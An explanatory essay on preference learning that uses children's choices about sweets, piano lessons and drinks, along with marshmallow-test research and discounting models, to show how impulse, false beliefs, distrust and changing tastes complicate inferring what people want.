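# Inferring What Children Want: A Test Case for Preference Learning

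## A child's choice as evidence of what the child wants

Preference learning is the task of inferring what a person values from their choices, statements or ratings, so that a system can act on those values. A film recommender uses what a viewer has watched to choose what to suggest next, and developers of chat assistants train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Most methods assume that people choose, at least roughly, what they want. That assumption is harder to rely on with children, who grab things they would have turned down an hour earlier, sometimes regret their choices, and like different things a few years later.

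In the sweets case, a six-year-old can have two sweets after 30 seconds or four after ten minutes, and takes the two. The case adapts an experiment by McCormack, O'Connor and colleagues (2019), in *Experiencing regret about a choice helps children learn to delay gratification*. The one change is that this child, unlike the children in the experiment, knows both amounts from the start. In the piano case, a seven-year-old wants to stop lessons. This case comes from a very common argument at home, not from an experiment. In the drink case, a four-year-old prefers Kool-Aid, a sweet fruit-flavoured drink, to coffee, and says they will still prefer it as a grown-up. In *What Will I Like Best When I'm All Grown Up?*, Bélanger, Atance and colleagues (2014) asked children aged three to five questions of this kind.

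What should an observer conclude about what each child wants?

### From choices to preferences

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice rather than hidden mental states, an approach now known as revealed preference. In the simplest version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, a person ranks X at least as high as Y if the person picks X from some set of options that also contains Y. These choices must be consistent to form a ranking. A child who picks X over Y on one occasion should not pick Y over X on another. A six-year-old who takes two sweets on Monday instead of waiting for four, then waits for four on Tuesday, breaks this condition, unless the observer treats the options on the two days as different.

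*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) distinguishes several meanings of "revealed preference". It can be a research programme for deriving value functions from choice data, the thesis that economists should admit no evidence except choices, or the much stronger thesis that a preference just is a pattern in choices. If the strongest thesis were true, we would not need to ask what the child who took two sweets wanted, because taking them would be the preference. Beck rejects this thesis, partly because nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believed. Someone who eats wasabi after mistaking it for avocado has not shown that they like wasabi. Choices are still evidence of preferences, but how good the evidence is depends on how the choice came about.

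Inverse reinforcement learning applies that idea to sequences of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the inverse method, an observer records what a person does, makes an assumption about how the person plans, and searches for the reward function that best explains the behaviour. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

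People are not perfectly consistent, so the method needs a rule that allows for lapses. The usual one is the softmax rule, under which the probability of an option rises with the exponential of its value:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\alpha U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha U(b)}}$$

Here $U(a)$ is the value of option $a$ to the chooser, the sum runs over all the options, and $\alpha$ sets how reliably the chooser picks the better one. At $\alpha = 0$ the choice is random, and when $\alpha$ is large the chooser picks the best option nearly every time. Economists call this formula the multinomial logit, and psychologists call it the Luce-Shepard rule. Rawat and Rust show that the two fields arrived at it with different explanations. In the economists' explanation, the choice only looks random because it depends on things the chooser knows about and the observer doesn't, which for a six-year-old might be a sore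 tummy or a friend waiting outside.

Suppose an observer of the sweets case thinks the child is equally likely to value "two soon" one unit more than "four later" or one unit less. Under the rule with $\alpha = 1$, a child who prefers two soon takes them with probability $e/(e+1)$, about 0.73, and a child who prefers four later takes the two with probability 0.27. After seeing the child take two sweets once, the observer uses Bayes' rule to assign a probability of 73 per cent to "prefers two soon". If the child does the same on three separate days, the odds become $e^3$ to 1, roughly 20 to 1, and the probability rises to 95 per cent. With $\alpha = 3$, a single choice would give the same probability.

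The formula depends only on the product of $\alpha$ and the gap in value, so a child with a mild preference who chooses carefully looks exactly like a child with a strong preference who chooses carelessly. We cannot tell them apart by observing this one choice, however many times it is repeated.

### Young children reason in a similar way

Something close to this rule describes how young children read other people. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) combined softmax with Bayes' rule and compared the resulting model with several experiments in which the child is the observer. In one of them, by Tamar Kushnir and colleagues, three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs out of a box of toys. For some children the box held only red discs, for others half were red, and for the rest only 18 per cent were. Each child then chose which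 of three toys the squirrel liked, and repeated the procedure with new toys. Random picking would select the squirrel's toy an average of 0.67 times in two tries. The children averaged 0.96 when the box held only that kind of toy, 1.29 when half the toys were of that kind, and 1.67 when 18 per cent were.

A squirrel with no preference would pull five red discs in a row from the half-red box about 3 per cent of the time, and from the box that was 18 per cent red about once in 5,300 attempts. Five red discs from an all-red box are no evidence of a preference, and the children's picks in that condition did not differ reliably from chance.

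Children also seem to infer how strong a preference is. In another experiment, a puppet chose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. Of 31 preschoolers, 86 per cent judged that the puppet liked A more than B, although it had picked B more often. The softmax rule implies the same judgment, since only consistent choices point to a large gap in value.

In an older study, Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik tested whether infants understand that another person's tastes can differ from their own. An adult showed delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, the opposite of most infants' tastes, and then held out a hand for food. Broccoli made up 12.5 per cent of the 14-month-olds' offers and 69 per cent of the 18-month-olds'. Lucas and colleagues explain the shift as a sensible response to growing evidence. A learner who has seen few choices can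 reasonably assume that everyone likes the same things, and drops that assumption after seeing enough exceptions. A recommender system does much the same as the younger infants when it knows little about a new user and relies on the average user's preferences.

The model fits well for one with so few adjustable parameters, though most of these experiments were done before it was developed. They are also easy cases, because the puppet faces no wait or temptation and knows what is in the box. Lucas and colleagues also assume that children treat preferences as stable over time. That is reasonable for a short session with a squirrel puppet, but a child who applied the same assumption to their own preferences over fifteen years would make the four-year-old's forecast about Kool-Aid.

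### Four ways a choice can mislead

The chooser may hold a false belief. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of a shopper who takes a can of anchovies. The choice fits two explanations equally well: the shopper wants anchovies, or wants tuna and has misread the label. Similarly, a six-year-old may not know how long ten minutes is, and the seven-year-old at the piano may think that lessons will always consist of scales. A false belief is more likely to affect the piano choice than the sweets choice, because wanting to stop depends on what the child expects carrying on to be like, whereas a child already knows what a sweet tastes like. The test is to correct the belief and see whether the choice changes.

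Impulse is harder to detect. A person chooses impulsively when they take a smaller reward soon, although they would rank the larger, later one higher if asked earlier or later. We can add a third hypothesis to the worked example, that the child ranks four sweets above two but at the table acts as though the two were worth one unit more. If all three hypotheses start equally likely, then after the child takes two sweets on three days, the observer assigns 49 per cent to "prefers two soon", 49 per cent to "prefers four but gives in", and 2 per cent to the remaining hypothesis. A thousand more days of the same choice would only raise the first two figures to 50 per cent each. The earlier figure of 95 per cent depended entirely on leaving out impulse.

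Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that the same behaviour can come from many pairings of a reward function with a way of planning, so anyone who infers the reward must first assume something about the planning. Their method assumes that people plan only a limited distance ahead, and lets that distance vary with the situation. It predicted 65 per cent of people's actions when crossing a simulated road, against 55 per cent for the standard method, and 72 per cent against 63 per cent in simulated highway driving. However, the rewards it inferred were consistent with those inferred by the standard method. The results are therefore good evidence that limited foresight helps to predict what people do, but much weaker evidence that it changes conclusions about what they want.

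In other setups, the conclusion does change. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a model that accounts for false beliefs and the overweighting of immediate rewards (discounting), as well as plain error. In one simulation, a diner ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the diner preferring the café, because the routes taken looked like those of someone who gives in when passing the doughnuts. A model that left out temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. The 0.59 is only slightly above even and depends on the starting assumptions, but simply counting visits would favor the doughnut shop.

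Noise is the least serious of the four problems. Mistakes such as a distracted child pointing at the wrong box fall in both directions, so they average out over many observations. Impulse biases choices in the same direction every time, so more observations make an observer who ignores it more confident in the wrong conclusion. Many methods risk this error because they treat every departure from good choosing as noise.

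Finally, the preference may be genuine but later change. The four-year-old does like Kool-Aid better than coffee, so the choice misleads only someone who uses it to plan for the adult. Some theorists hold that a deeper, stable preference persists through such apparent changes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several kinds of evidence against this view, including the experience of outgrowing childhood pleasures.

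A child who goes from piano to football to drums may be changing what they like or finding out what they liked all along, and the two are easy to confuse. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning to choose well. If the observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero, the observer can work out which option is best for the learner but cannot in general recover how much better it is. If the learner follows the softmax rule with steadily improving estimates of value, the observer can recover the values too. Both results assume that the learner has a fixed set of values to discover. Neither guarantee holds without that assumption, which the drink case removes.

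### The choice, the considered want and the later verdict

Sorting out these errors requires some standard for what the child "really" wants, and there are three candidates. The momentary choice is what a person picks at the time. Reflective endorsement is the approval a person would give now if informed, calm and able to think it through. It is close to what the philosopher Richard Arneson calls ideally considered preferences, and like them it is hard to determine for any given person, let alone a six-year-old. Future endorsement is the approval that the person's later self gives, or would give, to the earlier choice.

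What a child chooses now, what they would choose on reflection, and what their later self would prefer can differ. In the sweets case, the child chooses two sweets in the moment but would probably favour four on reflection. In the drink case, reflection changes nothing, because calm and information don't make coffee taste good to a four-year-old. Only the later self may disagree. The piano case is harder to judge, because the child wants to stop today, might or might not want to stop after thinking it over, and might at thirty be grateful for either decision.

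### Why children, and how far the comparison goes

Parents and teachers judge what children want every day, so a proposed rule can be checked against many ordinary judgements. Children also change quickly enough for the change to be studied, and the later self is often around to ask. But carers help shape the person whose verdict they may later appeal to, a complication that any long-lived preference learner would face. A child who has ten more years of lessons might become an adult who is glad of them partly because the lessons shaped what that adult wants.

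*A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, by the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, treats caregiving as an alignment problem that people already face, where alignment means getting a machine's goals to fit human ones. Carers pass on the values of earlier generations, but they also give children a protected space in which to alter or reject those values. Gopnik argues that care does not fit the usual picture of morality as a bargain between independent parties, because carers extend their own interests to include the child's, and their job is to turn someone who cannot yet decide into someone who can. In Gopnik's analogy the machine is the child and humanity is the parent. In preference learning the roles are reversed, and the machine is the carer trying to infer what the person wants. The argument rests on analogy rather than data, but one part of it still applies when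 the roles are reversed. A good carer does not aim only to satisfy the wants a child has now, or to determine the wants the child will have later.

The comparison with parents is weaker for adult users of AI, mainly because an assistant lacks a parent's authority. A parent may overrule a seven-year-old who wants to give up the piano, and most people think a parent sometimes should, but an assistant has no such standing with a grown woman who wants to do the same. People also expect a child's judgement to improve, which gives the later self some extra weight, but they don't presume that someone sees more clearly at sixty than at forty. Motives also differ. Gopnik ties care to particular, loving relationships, and notes that social media algorithms optimize for attention. A company running one of those algorithms can profit from the same impulses that a parent tries to help a child outgrow.

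Adults also misread labels, give in to doughnuts and change their tastes, and a system that ignores this will misjudge what they want, much as it would with a child. But the system may not be entitled to respond to both in the same way. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they value smoking only because they falsely believe it is harmless. Hardly anyone would hesitate to say no if the smoker were seven, but many people would want the AI to correct an adult's belief and then leave the decision to the adult.

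## Impulsive choices: what the waiting experiments show

The six-year-old who takes two sweets now over four later looks impulsive. Much of what people believe about such children comes from the marshmallow test, which the psychologist Walter Mischel and colleagues ran with more than 500 children, most of them about four, at Stanford University's nursery school between 1967 and 1973. An experimenter put a treat on the table and left the room. The child could wait for the experimenter to return with a larger amount, or ring a bell at any time and get the smaller one. A full wait usually lasted 15 minutes, but nobody told the children that. When the treat was in view and they had nothing to distract them, most children gave up, and the average wait was about six minutes.

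Mischel came to treat how long a child waited as a measure of self-control. On this reading, all the children want the larger treat, but some are better at resisting the smaller one. An observer who sees a child eat the marshmallow should then infer that the child preferred two but gave in. In the sweets case, no number of repeated choices could distinguish giving in from simply preferring the sooner reward, so it matters whether Mischel's reading is right.

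There is good evidence for part of it. In some versions Mischel's team covered the treats, or suggested that the children think of the marshmallows as clouds, and these tricks helped children wait longer. They don't change what the child will receive or when, so the longer waits are hard to explain if children are only weighing one marshmallow against two. *Waiting for the better reward*, a comparison of young children in two cultures, cites studies in which children with better inhibition (the ability to hold back a thought or action) waited longer, and one in which six to eight weeks of group play that exercised inhibition and working memory improved children's waiting. *Predicting Cognitive Control From Preschool to Late Adolescence and Young Adulthood* (Eigsti, Zayas and colleagues, 2006) found that preschoolers who kept their attention off the treat for more of the wait were more efficient,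 over ten years later, at a task that required quick responses to some signals and none to others.

### Whether the adult will come back with it

A child gains from waiting only if the second marshmallow arrives. Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational snacking*, gave 28 children aged three to five a reason to trust or distrust the experimenter before the marshmallow test. Each child started an art project with a jar of worn crayons, and the experimenter offered to fetch a much better set if the child would wait. Two and a half minutes later, she brought the new supplies to half the children and told the other half that she had made a mistake and there weren't any. Then she did the same with stickers. All the children waited both times, partly because the researchers had chosen a jar that was very hard to open.

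Children whose experimenter had kept her word waited 12 minutes and 2 seconds on average, and nine of the 14 lasted the full 15 minutes. Children whose experimenter had let them down waited an average of 3 minutes and 2 seconds, and only one of the 14 lasted the full time. The average in older studies, which gave children no particular evidence about the experimenter's reliability, was in between, at six minutes. The groups did not differ in smiling, fidgeting or apparent contentment at the start of the wait, so being upset about the crayons is unlikely to explain the difference. The gap is far too large to attribute to chance, even with only 14 children per group. Kidd and colleagues do not conclude that self-control is irrelevant, and five of the children with a reliable experimenter still ate the marshmallow early.

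Pesch and Koenig (2018), in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, adapted the procedure for 75 children aged three and four, in three groups of 25. The experimenter brought the baseline group the art supplies and stickers she had promised. She told each child in the second group that she wanted them to have the best set, then came back with nothing. She told each child in the third group that she was saving the best set for herself, then came back with a different set.

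| How the experimenter had behaved | Average wait | Waited the full 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Brought what she promised | 734 seconds | 72% |
| Meant well, brought nothing | 535 seconds | 40% |
| Kept the best, brought something else | 394 seconds | 28% |

Children waited reliably less than the baseline group after either kind of broken commitment, although the difference between the two kinds (535 versus 394 seconds) could be due to chance. The children whose experimenter kept the best supplies for herself did still receive new ones, so they should have waited nearly as long as the baseline group if they had only been tracking whether goods arrive.

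The children also divided paper coins between the experimenter and a stranger. Baseline children favoured the experimenter 72 per cent of the time, and the other children about half the time. But the broken commitments did not change how willing children were to ask her where a hidden object was, or to believe her answer, and all three groups said they liked her about equally. So a short wait may partly reflect less willingness to cooperate, and not only a lower estimate of the odds of getting a second marshmallow. Neither explanation has much to do with how the child feels about marshmallows, so the consequence for inferring the child's preferences is similar.

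Trust in another child also affects how long children wait. Koomen, Waddington and colleagues (2025), in *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?*, ran a cooperative version over video calls with 66 British five- and six-year-olds. The partner, a child working with the researchers, either promised not to eat his treat or admitted that he might. Children waited longer after the promise, and the result held without the 18 sessions that someone at home had accidentally interrupted.

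### How long to keep waiting

Suppose a child waits four minutes for a second marshmallow, then gives up and eats the first. If the child preferred one marshmallow now, they had no reason to wait at all, and if they preferred two later, they had no reason to stop waiting. It looks as though the child either changed their mind or lost control.

McGuire and Kable (2013), in *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification*, argue that a person with stable preferences and accurate judgement can start waiting for a reward and then give up when the length of the wait is unknown. Whether giving up is sensible depends on the kind of wait. If buses run every ten minutes, each minute at the stop brings the next one closer, so anyone who was right to start waiting should keep waiting. A reply to an email, by contrast, is likely within a day or two, but after three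 weeks of silence the sender should expect to wait much longer, if a reply comes at all. When the expected remaining wait grows with the time already spent, the sensible policy is to wait for a while and then stop.

A small calculation connects this with the broken promises. Suppose a child starts with no idea how often the adult keeps her word. Laplace's rule of succession says that after $n$ promises, $k$ of them kept, the chance that she keeps the next is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. That gives 3/4 after two kept promises and 1/4 after two broken ones. Suppose also that if the adult is going to deliver, the marshmallow arrives after five minutes on average, with the same chance in each further minute, and that otherwise it never arrives. Call $p_t$ the child's probability, after $t$ minutes with no sign of the adult, that it is still coming. By Bayes' rule,

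$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\, e^{-t/5}$$

Suppose a minute of waiting is as bad for the child as losing 1/25 of a marshmallow. The chance of a marshmallow in the next minute is roughly $p_t/5$, so waiting is worthwhile until $p_t$ falls to 1/5. This takes about 12.4 minutes for a child who starts at 3/4 and about 1.4 minutes for one who starts at 1/4.

The inputs are invented, so the results' resemblance to the 12 and 3 minutes that Kidd and colleagues measured is not evidence that children do this calculation. The two children in the example like marshmallows equally, dislike waiting equally, and never change their minds, yet an observer who ignored their beliefs would call one patient and the other impulsive.

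This defence is weaker when the child knows how long the wait will be. In the sweets case, the adult has said ten minutes. If the child trusts her, agrees to wait, and then gives up after eight minutes, the case for waiting is stronger than it was at the start because only two minutes remain. Giving up then would be much better evidence of impulse than giving up on an open-ended wait, provided the six-year-old can tell roughly how long ten minutes is.

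### Other treats, places and decades

How long children wait depends partly on the treat. *Everything everywhere all at once*, a paper on lay beliefs about self-control, describes a comparison in which Japanese children were better at waiting for food and American children were better at waiting to open gifts, possibly because they had different habits and norms about when to wait. Researchers would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about which group had more self-control depending on whether they tested only food or only gifts.

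Different ways of measuring self-control also give conflicting results. *Links Between Child Executive Function and Adjustment*, a study at three sites, notes that East Asian children outperform North American and European children on behavioural tests of executive function, the group of skills that includes inhibition and working memory. Yet in surveys, Chinese parents report particularly low levels of inhibition in their children. The parents may be holding their children to a stricter standard, or the tests and surveys may measure different things. Some children may also misunderstand the task. *Construct validity in cross-cultural, developmental research* warns that children easily misread complex instructions and that poor translation is a common source of error.

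Whether a wait counts as long also depends on when the child was tested. According to PsyPost's *Psychology says the patience many 1970s kids feel in their 50s* (2026), average waits on the marshmallow test have risen over 50 years, although 84 per cent of child development experts expected today's children to be less patient than those of the 1960s. A six-minute wait was ordinary in 1970 but would be relatively short now.

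### The same children, years later

The marshmallow test became famous mainly because of how the children did later. In 1990 Mischel's team reported that those who had waited longer at age four scored higher on the SAT, the American college admissions test, with a correlation of 0.57 for mathematics and 0.42 for the verbal section. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one. Mischel and colleagues had already described the wait as "an early indicator of an apparently long-term personal quality".

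But Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018) point out in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* that those SAT correlations came from only 35 children. The correlations also held only in what Mischel's team called the diagnostic condition, where the treat was visible and nobody suggested a way of coping. And the early studies did not account for family background, which could affect both how long children waited and their grades.

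Watts and colleagues used data on 918 children from ten sites across the United States who, at four and a half, took a version of the test with a seven-minute limit. They concentrated on the 552 whose mothers had not completed college. This group was closer to the general population, and fewer of them reached the limit (45 per cent, against 68 per cent of the other children), which left more variation to study. Among the 552, children who waited one standard deviation longer scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in mathematics and reading at 15. Adjusting for family background, the home and the child's early development reduced the figure to 0.08. Adjusting further for the child's skills and behaviour at the time of the test reduced it to 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Behaviour problems at 15 had almost no relation to waiting, even before adjustment.

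The small link that remained after adjusting for background came mostly from the first 20 seconds. Children who waited at least that long did better at age 15 than those who didn't, but waiting seven minutes rather than one made no clear difference. Holding out for 20 seconds hardly requires the willpower that people associate with the test.

Some of these adjustments are open to dispute. If self-control includes the ability to concentrate, then adjusting for a four-year-old's concentration removes some of the effect the researchers were looking for. But that objection applies mainly to the drop from 0.08 to 0.05. Most of the fall came earlier, when the researchers controlled for things like income, the mother's vocabulary and the child's development by age three. Laura Michaelson and Yuko Munakata reanalysed the same data in 2020 and were more optimistic about the test. They scored children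 only on whether they waited the full seven minutes, and found links with several outcomes in adolescence, the strongest with problem behaviour.

The children in this cohort were 26 in 2017 and 2018, when 702 of those who had taken the marshmallow test answered questions about their adult lives. Those who had waited longer at age four tended to have more education ($r = 0.17$) and a lower body mass index ($r = -0.17$). Waiting time was not reliably linked to the other seven outcomes, which included earnings, debt, depression, drug use and contact with the police. The link with education disappeared after adjustment for demographic background, and the link with body mass index disappeared after further adjustment for early development and the home environment. In a supplementary analysis that used the pass-or-fail score, children who had waited the full time still had a somewhat lower body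 mass index after every adjustment, but with so many tests, one such result could easily be due to chance.

Mischel's own sample has been followed the longest. Benjamin, Laibson, Mischel and colleagues (2019) surveyed 113 of the Stanford children, at an average age of 46, for *Predicting mid-life capital formation with pre-school delay of gratification*. They predicted in advance that preschool waiting time would be only very weakly related to 11 outcomes, including net worth, income and education, and the average correlation was indeed 0.02. An index that combined waiting time with questionnaires about self-regulation at ages 17, 27 and 37 had an average correlation of 0.19, and it predicted the outcomes equally well without the waiting time.

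That is a narrow sample of mostly wealthy people, nearly all with degrees, and only 34 of them had taken the diagnostic version. It doesn't show that childhood self-control is unimportant. Benjamin and colleagues compare their results with those from a cohort in Dunedin, New Zealand, where broader measures of childhood self-control did predict income and money problems at 32. They think the marshmallow test's main weakness is that it is a single observation. Their index drew on 86 responses per person, and a typical single questionnaire item predicted the outcomes about as weakly as the wait did in the diagnostic condition.

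### From one marshmallow to an impulsive child

Calling a child impulsive for taking one marshmallow assumes that the child preferred two marshmallows after a wait to one now, expected to get two by waiting, gave in to temptation anyway, and would tend to do the same in other situations.

Experimenters often check that a child prefers the larger amount to the smaller one, but getting the larger amount also means spending a long time alone in an unfamiliar room. A child who hates being left alone could calmly decide that one extra marshmallow isn't worth it, which would be a preference rather than an impulse. Agreeing to wait when the adult explains the rules is some evidence that the child does think the extra marshmallow is worth the wait, though a four-year-old may just be going along with an adult. It would help to ask the child about the whole bargain, including the wait, when there is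 no marshmallow on the table.

The inference most often fails because the assumption about belief is wrong, and the results from Kidd and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how badly. Suppose half of all children are impulsive. With the unreliable experimenter, 13 of 14 children gave up early. Even if every impulsive child gave up, at least 86 per cent of the others must have done so too, so seeing a child give up can raise the observer's probability that the child is impulsive from 50 per cent to at most 54 per cent. With the reliable experimenter, only five of 14 gave up, and the same behaviour could be very informative because all five may have been impulsive. The exact figures would shift with a larger sample, but an observer who doesn't know whether the child trusted the adult can't tell whether giving up is evidence of impulsiveness.

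Temptation is the best supported of the four assumptions, because hiding the treat or thinking about clouds changes how long children wait without changing the reward. But pleasant thoughts might make waiting less tedious, and a perfectly rational child would then wait longer. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to vary how tempting the treat looks while keeping the wait equally boring, which is difficult with four-year-olds.

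Little evidence supports inferring a lasting trait from how long a child waits on one occasion. In Mischel's sample, the correlation between how long children waited in preschool and their later scores on self-regulation questionnaires was 0.16. Among the 702 people in the American cohort, how long they waited at age four had essentially no relation to how impulsive they considered themselves at 26.

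A preference learner can therefore take a short wait as evidence of impulse on that occasion if the child had said beforehand that the larger reward was worth the wait, knew how long the wait would be, and had reason to trust whoever made the offer. Without that background, it should keep other explanations open. The sweets case as described specifies only the length of the wait. The learner should also consider the system's own record. If a recommender has repeatedly promised something better further down the list and failed to supply it, users who take the first acceptable item have learned not to rely on its promises, and it would be wrong to interpret their choices as impatience.

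We can't judge whether a child was wrong to eat the marshmallow early from how her life turns out. Suppose a girl eats it after a minute and later does badly at school. The adjusted results make it doubtful that not waiting, or whatever it measures, did much to cause the bad grades, since family circumstances account for most of the link. The same circumstances can also make not waiting the right decision. Kidd and colleagues ask readers to imagine a four-year-old in a crowded shelter, for whom "the only guaranteed treats are the ones you have already swallowed." That child may well have a harder life than one from a stable home, and would still be right to eat the marshmallow. Kidd and colleagues also suggest that growing up with broken promises may itself contribute to worse outcomes. If so, the remedy is for adults to keep their promises, and overruling the child's choices would not address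 the cause. The follow-up studies also compare different children, so they cannot show how this girl would have done at school if she had waited. Her only known loss from eating early is a second marshmallow, if the adult was really going to bring it.

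## The myopic-choice model

Suppose the six-year-old says at breakfast that four sweets after a wait are better than two almost immediately, and then takes the two at eleven o'clock. According to the myopic-choice model, the child had the same values at both times but gives extra weight to whatever is about to arrive, and by eleven the two sweets were only 30 seconds away. To make predictions with this model, we need a discount function, a rule for how much of its value a reward keeps when it is delayed.

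### Three discount functions

Economists usually assume exponential discounting, in which each extra minute of delay removes the same proportion of a reward's value. In hyperbolic discounting, value falls quickly over the first few minutes and more slowly after that. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a simplified version of the hyperbolic curve. If $D(d)$ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps at a delay of $d$, the three functions are:

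$$D_{\text{exp}}(d)=\gamma^{d} \qquad D_{\text{hyp}}(d)=\frac{1}{1+kd} \qquad D_{\text{quasi}}(d)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d=0\\ \beta\delta^{d} & \text{if } d\geq 1\end{cases}$$

A more impatient person has a larger $k$, or a smaller $\gamma$, $\beta$ or $\delta$.

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that people who keep reconsidering their plans will in general stick to them only if they discount exponentially, which means at a constant rate. The importance of 1958 relative to 1957 is then the same whether the person judges it in 1956 or in 1957, so the later decision confirms the earlier plan. Under any other rate, the person can change their mind without having learned anything. Strotz attributes this inconsistency only to weights that depend on how near a date is, not to caring about the date itself. For example, someone may look forward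 to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and that reason doesn't get stronger as the day approaches.

In *Specious Reward*, Ainslie (1975) built a psychological theory of impulsiveness on such changes of mind. The hyperbolic curve came from experiments on animals, and psychologists later found that it described people too. With $k = 0.2$ per minute, an immediate reward loses value at a rate of 20 per cent a minute, while one ten minutes away loses value at less than 7 per cent a minute.

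Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, adopted the quasi-hyperbolic function because it keeps the main feature of the hyperbolic curve and is nearly as easy to work with as the exponential one. The function divides time into periods, reduces the value of everything after the present period by a fixed share set by $\beta$, and otherwise discounts exponentially. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced it in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next, and Laibson applied it to a single person's present and future selves.

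### The sweets case at different distances

In the sweets case, two sweets arrive after half a minute and four after ten minutes. If each sweet is worth one unit, a hyperbolic discounter takes the two when

$$\frac{2}{1+0.5k} > \frac{4}{1+10k}$$

which holds when $k$ is greater than 1/9. At $k = 0.2$ the two sweets are worth 1.82 and the four are worth 1.33. If someone puts the same choice to the same child in advance, both delays get longer and the gap closes.

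| When the child is asked | Value of two sweets | Value of four sweets |
|---|---|---|
| At the table | 1.82 | 1.33 |
| 4 minutes before | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10 minutes before | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour before | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The ranking reverses at four minutes. In general, it reverses at $9 - 1/k$ minutes, so a hyperbolic discounter who is asked more than nine minutes ahead prefers four sweets, however large $k$ is.

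An exponential discounter can also take the two sweets, if $\gamma$ is below about 0.93, so that a reward loses at least 7 per cent of its value every minute. But asking an hour earlier multiplies both values by $\gamma^{60}$, so this child prefers two sweets at breakfast as well. The quasi-hyperbolic child's choice depends on the length of a period. If a period is one minute and $\delta = 1$, the two sweets count as immediate, and the child takes them when $\beta$ is below a half. If a period is ten seconds, neither reward is immediate and the child waits. If a period is a day, both are immediate and the child also waits. The function doesn't specify how long a period is, and this matters more for choices about sweets than for choices about pensions.

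Now take a child who does not discount at all but thinks the four sweets have less than an even chance of arriving, perhaps because the adult has broken promises before. At a probability of 0.4, four sweets are worth 1.6, so this child takes the two, as the impulsive child does. Unlike the impulsive child, this child gives the same answer when asked an hour earlier, because the adult is no more trustworthy then.

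Asking about both distances in one sitting may not be enough to tell these children apart, though. Suppose a perfectly patient child suspects that the adult might withdraw the offer at any moment, but does not know how likely this is. If the child's guesses about the risk per minute follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2, the average chance that a treat is still available after $d$ minutes is exactly $1/(1+0.2d)$. This child prefers two sweets if the offer starts now and four if it starts in an hour, just like the impulsive child in the table. The two children choose differently only when the hour has passed and the offer still stands. By then the patient child has good evidence that the adult is reliable and waits for the four sweets, while the impulsive child takes the two. To find a real reversal, an observer has to ask the same child about the same sweets twice, and check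 that the child learned nothing relevant in between.

### A short horizon is different from steep discounting

"Myopic" has a second meaning in this literature. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) uses it for an agent that plans only a few steps ahead. Such an agent takes a small nearby reward because it doesn't consider a larger one beyond its horizon. This corresponds to a discount function that gives full weight to rewards within the horizon and none to rewards beyond it.

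A child with a five-minute horizon takes the two sweets, as a steep discounter does. If asked an hour ahead, this child has no preference, because both rewards are beyond the horizon. If asked four minutes ahead, the child prefers the two, because only they are within it. The child never prefers the four, however far ahead the question is asked. The remedies also differ, because a reminder that four sweets are coming may be enough to bring them within the child's horizon, whereas a steep discounter already knows about them.

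The piano case may depend on this distinction. A seven-year-old who wants to stop lessons may have thought about being able to play well in three years and decided it is too far off to matter, or may never have thought about it. A parent can find out fairly easily by raising the subject.

### Naive and sophisticated children

A discount function leaves open what someone expects of their own future choices. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, compare the extremes of naive people, who believe their future preferences will match their current ones, and sophisticated people, who know exactly how their preferences will change. The naive six-year-old sincerely says at breakfast that they will wait for four sweets. The sophisticated one expects to give in and might ask a parent to put the two sweets away, a form of commitment that the naive child sees no need for. O'Donoghue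 and Rabin think most people are partly naive and partly sophisticated.

Foresight makes people behave better with unpleasant tasks. A naive child puts off piano practice every day, believing that tomorrow will be different, while a sophisticated child expects to keep putting it off and so starts sooner. But foresight can make people behave worse with pleasant things.

Suppose a jar holds two sweets on Monday, three on Tuesday, five on Wednesday and eight on Thursday, and a child may empty it only once. Let $\beta = 1/2$ and $\delta = 1$, with a day as the period, so that anything later than today counts for half. A child with no bias waits until Thursday and gets eight. The naive child compares two sweets on Monday with half of eight and waits, does the same on Tuesday, and takes the five on Wednesday because five is more than half of eight. The sophisticated child reasons backwards from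 Wednesday, when she knows she would take the five. Waiting on Tuesday is therefore worth only two and a half, so she would take the three. Waiting on Monday is then worth only one and a half, so she takes the two.

The naive and sophisticated children have the same values and the same bias, but the naive child gets five sweets and the sophisticated child gets two. An observer who assumed that every child is naive would infer from the sophisticated child's choice on Monday that $\beta$ is below 1/4, since only then would two sweets beat the prospect of eight. The true value is 1/2, so the observer would mistake the child's self-knowledge for much greater impulsiveness.

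### Inferring values and biases together

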